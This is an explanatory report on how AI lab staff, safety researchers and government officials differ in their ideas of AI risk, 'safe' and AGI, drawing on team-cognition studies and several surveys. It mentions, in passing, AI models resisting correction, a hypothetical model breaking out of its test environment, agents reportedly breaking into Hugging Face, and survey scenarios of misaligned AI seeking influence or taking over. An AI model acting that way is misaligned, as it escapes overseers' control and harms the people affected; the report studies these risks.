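# How AI lab staff, safety researchers and government officials differ in their ideas of AI risk

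## The three groups and the ways they can disagree

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, which are among the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at the time of their release. Many people who build, study or regulate these models fear that they could do serious harm. A criminal might use one to break into a hospital's computers or to get help with a biological weapon. A model might also pursue goals that its developers never intended, and resist correction. The term "AI risk" covers all these dangers, but people who use it often have different ones in mind. They also use related words, such as "safe", "aligned" and "under control", to mean different things.

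Three groups would have to act together if a frontier model caused an emergency. Lab staff work for the companies that train frontier models, as researchers, executives or anything in between, and would probably see the trouble first. Safety researchers work mainly on the safety of advanced AI, inside or outside those companies, and may be best placed to interpret what the model did. Officials are legislators and their staff, ministers, civil servants, military officers and regulators, and only they can compel a company to act against its wishes.

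The groups overlap. A safety researcher employed by an AI company belongs to two of them, and people change jobs. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making language models act as people intend, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, later joined the AI company Anthropic. People from different groups also publish together. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) was written by people at RAND (a policy research institute), Redwood Research (an AI safety nonprofit) and several security firms, with input from more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts. One of its authors, Everett Smith, did his share of the work at RAND and is now a co-founder of a startup that sells tools for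 monitoring AI agents. A quotation is therefore hard to interpret without its date and the speaker's employer at the time.

Members of each group also disagree with one another. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI opposed the bill, while more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from OpenAI, signed a letter supporting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Safety researchers disagree about what "safety" covers, among other things.

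### Shared mental models and representational gaps

These groups may lack what psychologists who study teams call a shared mental model, an understanding of a task and its dangers that is similar enough for people to anticipate one another's actions. The idea came from watching expert teams, which often coordinate with hardly a word. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) gave the early account in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, where team members understand the key parts of their situation in compatible ways, so each can predict what the others need.

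For teams, the evidence that this helps is fairly strong. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of "team cognition", or how a team holds the knowledge it needs. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one, team cognition correlated at .43 with how well members planned and worked together, and at .38 with performance. The correlation with performance fell to .31 when researchers used objective measures, such as targets destroyed in a simulation, instead of ratings by a supervisor or the team itself. A team's cohesion and its members' behavior explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised that to 18.4%.

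Team cognition includes shared mental models and "transactive memory", in which members know different things but each knows who knows what. In those numbers, measures of similar or accurate knowledge, which shared-mental-model studies use, correlated at .32 with performance, while measures of who knows what correlated at .44. So a minister and an engineer may not need the same understanding of a neural network, as long as the minister knows whom to ask and can trust the answer. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* draws a similar caution from medicine, that complete overlap between people's models may be neither necessary nor best, though a failure to share them can lead to errors.

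*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a later pooling of 107 studies, found a correlation of .35 between shared understanding and team performance. The correlation was .41 in teams that depend heavily on outsiders. Niler and colleagues reason that such teams have fewer other supports, like settled routines and everyday contact. An AI emergency would put people in much the same position. But the study found no meaningful difference between teams of similar specialists and mixed teams, so it doesn't support the idea that mixing professions makes shared understanding more valuable. Causation also runs both ways, since working together builds shared understanding as well as benefiting from it. And the studies looked at crews, project groups and management teams, whereas a company, a ministry and a handful of independent researchers are not a team in that sense.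 The findings justify expecting some harm from mismatched understanding, but they don't show how much.

Cronin and Weingart (2007) called this kind of mismatch a representational gap. In *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, they argued that specialists tend to perceive the same task differently and so disagree about what success requires. They expected these gaps to cause conflict because teammates are then trying to solve "essentially incompatible problems". Two laboratory studies in *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* support the claim. The gaps hurt communication and increased personal conflict, and the conflict was associated with worse performance.

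Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses all want the patient to live, but they come from different professions and work in changing combinations. Their understanding of the plan can diverge, which may affect patients most in a crisis, according to *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*. A similar divergence could occur if an AI model broke out of its test environment. An engineer at the company might see a fault and want to wipe the machines and restart. A safety researcher might see rare evidence of how the model behaves when it gets the chance, and want every log preserved. An official might see an intrusion with victims who need to be told. All three might say "contain it", but the engineer's way of containing it could destroy the evidence the researcher needs.

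### Differences of meaning, belief and interest

A representational gap can hide three kinds of disagreement, each with a different remedy, and real arguments usually involve more than one. Two parties may differ in meaning, using the same word for different things, and may agree once someone replaces the word. They may differ in belief, meaning the same thing but expecting different facts, and evidence could change their minds. Or they may differ in interest, agreeing on meaning and facts but wanting different outcomes, which only bargaining, law or a change of incentives will settle. "Interest" here includes what people value as well as what they stand to gain.

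In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to identify the first kind of disagreement. He starts from William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree about how both of them moved. He does go round it in the sense of passing to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense of getting behind it. Once someone separates these two senses, the dispute disappears.

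For harder cases, Chalmers proposes the "method of elimination". The parties stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and whose resolution would help resolve the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute was substantive, and they can argue about that sentence instead. Otherwise, the dispute was probably only about the word.

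In an invented example, a release manager at an AI company tells a ministry that a new model is safe. An independent safety researcher replies that it is not, and the ministry's adviser says that it cannot be safe if nobody knows who pays when it injures someone. Each means something different by "safe". The manager means that the model does what its designers built it to do, the researcher that it will behave the same way when nobody is testing it, and the adviser that it will not hurt people, even when it works as designed.

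These readings are realistic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, found AI researchers using "safety" to mean both preventing accidental failures and steering systems towards human values. Khlaaf objects to both uses because engineers who certify dangerous machinery use the word to mean preventing harm to people, nature or property, and a system can cause harm while meeting its specification. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user at legal speed brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. The car could meet the lane requirement and still cause a crash. Khlaaf concludes that equating safety with meeting intent has let AI developers avoid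 accountability. That seems too harsh on some of them, since much alignment research starts from a worry about harm to outsiders. Still, the manager in the invented exchange makes this mistake in the letter.

With "safe" out of the way, the parties can test plainer sentences.

| Sentence | Manager | Researcher | Adviser | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's tests the model refused nearly all requests for help with weapons. | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Nothing |
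| Customers will see the same behaviour as the testers saw. | Accepts | Rejects | Unsure | A difference of belief |
| An early release is worth a small chance, whose size all accept, of serious harm to people who never use the model. | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | A difference of interest |

The second sentence passes Chalmers's check for whether it was part of the original dispute. The manager would presumably have withdrawn his letter if he had come to reject it, and the researcher would have lost her main objection if she had come to accept it. More testing might settle the second sentence, but it will not settle the third, because there the parties already agree about the odds. Chalmers's method does not separate differences in belief from differences in interest, so the third row also requires asking whether the parties would still disagree if they accepted all the same facts.

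The method has an exception that bears on this row. Some words may be so basic that banning them leaves no way to state a real dispute. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". Without that word, its speakers could not express a moral disagreement, even though the disagreement was not about a word. Arguments over whether people *ought* to accept a risk may be close to this case, so parties who cannot restate their argument without "ought" may still disagree.

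Chalmers also points out that people can appear to agree because they use the same words in different senses. The manager, the researcher and the adviser could all sign a declaration that frontier models must be safe, and each could mean something different by "safe". This is arguably worse than an open quarrel, since nobody has a reason to ask what the others meant until they have to act on the declaration.

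Differences of meaning can also cause harm. Chalmers grants that words matter when a law, contract or promise depends on them. If a regulation requires a company to report every "safety incident", that phrase is a trigger, a stated condition that obliges someone to report, stop or intervene, and the company's duty to report depends on what "safety" means. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted included harmonized terminology among their priorities for AI security, but not among the ten they rated most important.

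### What the evidence can show about belief

Evidence about what these groups think comes mainly from surveys, sworn testimony, laws, company policies and public statements. Each was produced for a purpose that influences its content.

Only surveys, which put the same question to many people, often anonymously, can support an estimate of how common a view is within a group. That estimate is only as good as the sample, and people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply. Respondents also interpret words such as "catastrophe" differently. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) compared methods across 23 studies and found that rating scales record what people think but miss how they connect their ideas. Agreement on such scales went with better performance, but only methods that captured the connections predicted how well teams worked together. Two groups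 could therefore give the same probability of disaster while imagining different routes to it.

Sworn testimony comes from a named person who must answer follow-up questions and risks prosecution for lying. It is good evidence for facts the witness knows, such as which tests a company ran. It is weaker evidence for forecasts, because a witness can slant an opinion without lying. The committee also chooses whom to hear, and lawyers may have reviewed the opening statement.

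A law contains wording that enough legislators would accept. It reveals almost nothing about any one legislator's beliefs, since people also vote for bills out of party loyalty or as part of a trade. Legal definitions also have to be enforceable. Senate Bill 1047 defined the models it covered partly by the computing power and money used to train them, because regulators can measure both. Legislators could support those thresholds without believing that danger begins there.

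Company policies are better guides to conduct, because staff may consult them in an emergency. They record what a company was willing to commit to on the day of publication, and the company can rewrite them. They are poor evidence of what employees think. For example, some OpenAI staff backed the California bill that their employer opposed.

Public statements, such as interviews and open letters, are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to shape for an audience. The speaker's stake is sometimes on record. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations match services sold by Irregular, the security company where three of them work, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for signs of influence. A speaker with a stake may still be sincere, since someone convinced that audits prevent disasters has a good reason to start an auditing firm. But outsiders cannot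 easily tell conviction from salesmanship on the basis of one statement. Statements the same person made before taking the job, or against the employer's interest, are stronger evidence.

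## Which dangers each group puts first

People who work in US national security rank hostile use of AI above every other threat. AI researchers, most of them at universities, also worry mainly about what people will do with AI, but they describe more ordinary uses. Leaders in AI safety give much higher odds to human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, yet they most want extra effort to go toward preventing people from using AI to seize power. Lab staff are the hardest group to assess because none of the research teams behind these findings drew a sample from the companies that train frontier models. The teams also asked different questions, which accounts for some of the differences between groups.

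### Officials

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. According to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Because this is a convenience sample, its percentages cannot be generalized to the whole national security workforce. Of the 111, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress or its support agencies. Respondents without government experience include academics, technologists and people from private firms. The respondents are therefore officials only in a loose sense, since some have left government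 and others never worked in it.

IST asked respondents to rank their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, made the top three for 72%. Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation followed at 51%. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied at 39%. Together, these four threats took about two-thirds of the top-three places.

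The gradual ceding of agency is the only one of these dangers that doesn't require an attacker. It also differs from the rogue AI in many safety researchers' scenarios, because people hand over decisions bit by bit and the AI doesn't have to rebel. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure how many officials fear misalignment.

The phrase "national security" may lead people to think of enemies. When IST asked about AI in the armed forces, the leading concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions until human commanders could not keep up, which 62% put in their top three. The 42 respondents who answered questions about nuclear weapons most often chose mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, with 62% putting each in their top three. An official may therefore rank hostile use as the main danger to the country but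 error as the main danger in a weapons system.

Respondents expected the largest benefits in some of the same areas as the dangers. Asked which functions could gain most from AI, 78% chose cybersecurity and defense, and 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning. IST also asked them to divide 100 points of imaginary funding among six pairings of AI with another technology. AI with software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, while an even split would have given each pairing about 17. An official who fears AI-enabled hacking may therefore want defenders to have more capable AI sooner, while a safety researcher with the same fear may want it later.

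Respondents chose speed of response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and industry (38%) as the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. Their written comments help to explain these choices. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to find themes in the comments, then checked them against the full text. Many respondents described a national security establishment that underestimates the pace of AI progress, lacks technical staff and cannot test AI systems for itself, so it depends on companies' claims. Officials who rely on those claims may still not trust them. One respondent complained that companies keep promising everything while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today".

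The respondents also disagreed in their comments. One thought that leaders dwelt on risk so much that they held back innovation, while another expected AI to become more powerful and dangerous sooner. Some wanted to win the competition with China, and others wanted money for arms control. Several objected to treating AI as a tool that the government buys, because they thought it already changed deterrence and shortened the time leaders have to decide. One suggested that the most important contest may be over whose models smaller countries adopt.

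The sample probably leans towards people who already take AI seriously, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. Among respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, hosts a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favor those near the top. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports Tkeshelashvili's warning that the survey ended just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Respondents today might give a higher rank to AI systems acting on their own.

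Members of Congress are harder to survey, but many of them talk about AI in public. The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's statements on AI, which cost a few hundred dollars. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work), how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far rivalry with China shaped their views.

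Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most of the rest discussed AI with China in mind. The list of members who take AGI seriously has 21 names from both parties, and seven are described as worried only or mostly about losing a race to China. Others on the list, such as the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, also express concern about safety. The members who worried most about humanity as a whole were mainly Democrats, though the numbers are small.

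The author calls these scores noisy, found at least one minor error in the quotes and spot-checked only some of the scores. The scale for China also combines how often members mention the country with how much it drives their position. A commenter who works in politics raised a more basic objection, that members can voice concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Members who say nothing may also have views on AI but no occasion to air them. The post is fair evidence that few members discuss AGI in public, but weak evidence of what any of them would do in an emergency.

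### AI researchers

Researchers who publish AI papers are a broader group than lab staff or safety researchers, and most who answer surveys work at universities. Their views are still relevant because journalists and politicians cite them as "the experts" and many lab staff come from the same profession.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), which emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people with recent AI papers in an open online repository. The team collected answers between June 20 and July 22, 2024, and kept 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of the people invited. (The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey.) Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

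The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, appearing in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team described as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came up in 3.4%.

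The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of the answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one. So only between 3% and 12% of the answers concerned the dangers that many safety researchers study. This fits Field's (2025) observation, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, that experts are often skeptical of research on catastrophic risk.

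Officials and AI researchers both seem to put misuse near the top, but they probably mean different things by it. IST's examples were biological and cyber weapons in an adversary's hands. The UCL team used "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use and put deliberate harm in a separate category, malicious use. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific use. An official and a professor could therefore agree that misuse is the main danger while the official imagines an engineered pathogen and the professor imagines a hospital that trusts a wrong diagnosis.

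According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named environmental harm. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Researchers' beliefs about AGI mattered at least as much as their employer. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who thought it was not inevitable.

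AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks researchers for probabilities instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues there, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half of them gave a probability of 5% or more. AI Impacts ran the next round in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Like the UCL survey, both rounds predate the AI agents and incidents of 2026.

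### How the question shapes the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Some questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had not recruited from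 any of the main AI ethics conferences.

Critics also pointed out that several of the group's funders support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat to human survival. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism, that asking researchers only for a probability gives them no way to say that they see the risk differently.

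Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of all others. On the charge of bias, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. This answers the complaint about motives better than the complaint about wording, because a question can push estimates up whatever its author believes.

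The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides good evidence that wording affects forecasts. The combined forecast reached 50% by 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but not until 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so the two dates ought to be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

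The UCL method is also biased, but in the other direction. When respondents chose from a list of negative effects, they most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Yet in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.1% training data and 0.9% fraud. People tick many things on a list that they would not think to write down. Asking for "one thing" also leaves out a person's second worry, however serious it is. O'Donovan and colleagues also take a side in this dispute, arguing that policymakers should attend to present harms instead of speculating about future ones.

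Because of these differences, one group of people could produce both surveys' headline figures. In the IST survey, 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Compared with the 3.4% in the UCL survey, this makes officials look nearly eight times as worried as AI researchers. But suppose 100 people answer both questions as follows.

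| People | Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million by 2050 | The one thing that worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% or more | AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity |
| 11 | 10% or more | Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen |
| 13 | 10% or more | Job losses or fake news |
| 1 | Under 10% | AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity |
| 73 | Under 10% | Bias, hype, privacy and other harms |

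Here 26 people give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but only three name existential risk first. These answers are consistent. The 11 who fear terrorists think a catastrophe is as likely as the first two do, but they expect people to cause it, so a researcher would classify their answers as malicious use. The 13 in the third row think there is a real chance of catastrophe but are almost certain about the harm they named.

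The one person in the fourth row has the opposite mismatch. She thinks any catastrophe is unlikely, but she names extinction first because of its expected death toll. She puts the chance of extinction at only 1%, which for eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, compared with one million for a 10% chance of 10 million deaths.

The surveys also differed in whom they reached, when they were done, and which harms they asked about. Most IST respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1%, so most of those who gave a catastrophe a chance of 10% or more were probably thinking of one that humanity would survive.

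### Safety researchers

Van Erven's complaint about missing mechanisms would not apply to an earlier survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. In August 2020 the team behind *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organizations in the field, and 75 replied. That response rate of 56% is far higher than those of the surveys of AI researchers. The team asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then to estimate how likely each of five routes was to have led there:

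- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose all control over the future when those systems become capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war itself causes the catastrophe.
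- People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

The typical respondent spread the probability widely. The median for each of the five routes was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The first three routes involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. Even people who studied these dangers for a living put much of the probability on war, misuse and routes that the team had not listed.

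Respondents' estimates varied widely around the medians. At least one respondent gave each route 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as about the odds on a fair die). Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single dominant system, the best known of the five routes. The team cautioned that some may have done so only because they had come to think other disasters were more likely to happen first.

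In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people who would attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The AI Impacts question was similar, so the gap between this median and the AI researchers' median probably comes more from beliefs, and from who gets invited to such a meeting, than from wording.

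Question wording may explain more of the gap with officials, because IST asked only about extinction and used a 50-year period. Some people at the summit treated extinction and disempowerment very differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The organizers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger of people using AI to take power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more put into it. A takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most associated with this community, scored −0.14. Almost all of that slight preference for fewer resources came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it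 sooner tended to want more.

These scores do not rank the dangers by size. Someone may think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still think it already gets more attention than other neglected problems. One critic noted that respondents could take the question to be about dividing a fixed budget or about which efforts should grow, which would lead to different answers. He also objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos urging more attention to power grabs. An organizer accepted part of the criticism but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter pointed out that researchers who focus on present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

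Officials and safety leaders both see much of the danger as coming from people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, but they have different people in mind. The IST respondents mostly described foreign adversaries, criminals and terrorists. The summit's phrase, "AI-enabled human takeover", can also cover a takeover by one's own government. One attendee thought that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, and that the risk of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those same agencies. Someone who believes this may hesitate to hand an agency control of a frontier model in an emergency, even if the two agree on every technical fact.

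### Lab staff

None of IST, the UCL team or AI Impacts set out to sample employees of frontier companies, so the evidence about lab staff is indirect. The closest available group is the industry respondents in the UCL survey, who named existential risk about as often as academics did. But anyone who had posted an AI paper could qualify, whatever their employer made, and they answered in mid-2024.

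Former company staff are another substitute. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports an older survey sent directly to people who had recently left OpenAI and to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Former staff can speak more freely, but some may have left because they were worried, and colleagues who stayed may see things differently.

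In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter dated July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warn of a real risk that development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". More than 1,000 researchers and engineers had signed by August, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

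The signatories' stated fear is much closer to the concerns of safety researchers than to the misuse that IST respondents ranked highest. But signing a letter about one danger does not mean ranking it above the others, and an engineer could sign this one while worrying more about biological weapons. The signatories also chose to take part, and safety researchers inside the companies were presumably among the keenest to sign. The 1,000 signatures cannot be converted into a percentage unless we know how many employees saw the letter, and those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared their employer's reaction or never heard of it. The letter is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few dissidents, as the 2024 letter from AI company employees in support of California's bill already suggested. Measuring how common it is would require asking a random sample of each company's staff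 IST's ranking question anonymously.

### Officials and biologists compared

Melissa Hopkins, who advises on emerging technology at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, spoke at the launch of the IST survey. Mauro reports that she was surprised by how much the national security respondents agreed that AI raises the risk of biological weapons. She had heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

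Hopkins slightly misquoted the figures. In IST's report, 33% of respondents thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years, for a total of 70%. Only 25 respondents answered the biological and chemical questions, so 70% is 17 or 18 people. Hopkins also contributed to the IST report, and her impression of the other side comes from conversations rather than a survey. Most of the people she had in mind are not lab staff either, since models that design proteins or genomes are different from the general-purpose models that OpenAI or Anthropic train.

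Still, the IST respondents' comments suggest why the professions might differ. Most accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but many thought design was the easy part. One called it "neat and exciting and scary", but far less important than being able to grow a pathogen, store it and spread it. People who have worked in a laboratory know those difficulties and may give them more weight than people whose job is to anticipate attacks. The two groups would then disagree mostly about which step is hardest, and experiments could narrow that disagreement. Until then, if a company reported that its model had helped a stranger design a virus, an official might treat the report as the start of an attack, while a biologist might want to know whether the stranger had a laboratory.

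## What each group means by AGI and superintelligence

In IST's survey of national security practitioners, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2032. AI experts on another panel, who answered a similar-sounding question at about the same time, gave 2050. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters he thought AGI was already here. These people disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they also use different tests for AGI, and a model can pass one while failing another.

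### The main definitions

An early definition of AGI, from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, was AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, quotes this definition in its briefing *AGI*.

Companies later defined AGI in terms of work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether nursing and plumbing count. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) paraphrases the definition as performing all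 such work as well as people or better. Requiring all such work makes the test much harder, though AI would only have to match people rather than outperform them.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a five-level scale for AGI. At the lowest level, "Emerging", a system roughly matches unskilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. At the second, "Competent", it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult at most of these tasks, which is closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. At the highest, "Superhuman", it outperforms every skilled person. The scale lets people agree on a model's level without settling whether to call it AGI.

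ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds puzzles to test AI, instead defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that had memorized the skills of every profession would not qualify if it learned new things slowly.

The working definition at METR, an organization of safety researchers, is AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as experts, even on complex projects that last months. It suits METR's aim of describing what such a system might do to the world, from drug discovery to cyberattacks.

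For the IST survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, but they did not specify which humans they were using for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the longest test for AGI. The system must be for sale, beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction.

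| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, "Competent" level | The median skilled adult | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | None on autonomy |
| ARC Prize | Humans, unspecified | Learning any skill a human can | Human efficiency |
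| METR | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work | Includes projects lasting months |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Humans, unspecified | Knowledge and intelligence in all domains | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th percentile of professionals, as of 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |

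These definitions differ in what an AI must achieve, so more evidence about AI won't make them converge. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares DeepMind's ladder, ARC Prize's learning test and a psychological test battery based on a well-educated adult. He writes that they are three different quantities, although people tend to treat them as rough measurements of the same thing.

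The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. In the IST survey it meant significantly surpassing humans in knowledge and intelligence in all domains. DeepMind's top level requires an AI to beat 100% of skilled people, though it could do so narrowly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has a less demanding definition. Its "artificial superintelligence" must match or exceed human performance across most domains, work autonomously for long stretches, and be something that might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Many researchers would call a system that meets the first of these conditions AGI, so a senator and an engineer could agree on what a system can do while the senator calls it superintelligence and the engineer calls it AGI.

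### How wording and sample move the date

In the IST survey, 80% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2035. The median forecast for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said that it would never happen. The median gap between the two was five years. (It isn't six because the median of each person's gap need not equal the difference between the two medians.)

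Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

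The 2050 date applies only if the panel comes to agree this century, so the gap with the IST survey is probably wider than 18 years. Someone who holds both of the median expert's views gives an 80% chance of agreement this century, so her overall chance reaches 50% only when her conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). On a straight line between her 50% date of 2050 and her 75% date of 2065, that happens in about 2057, 25 years after the IST median.

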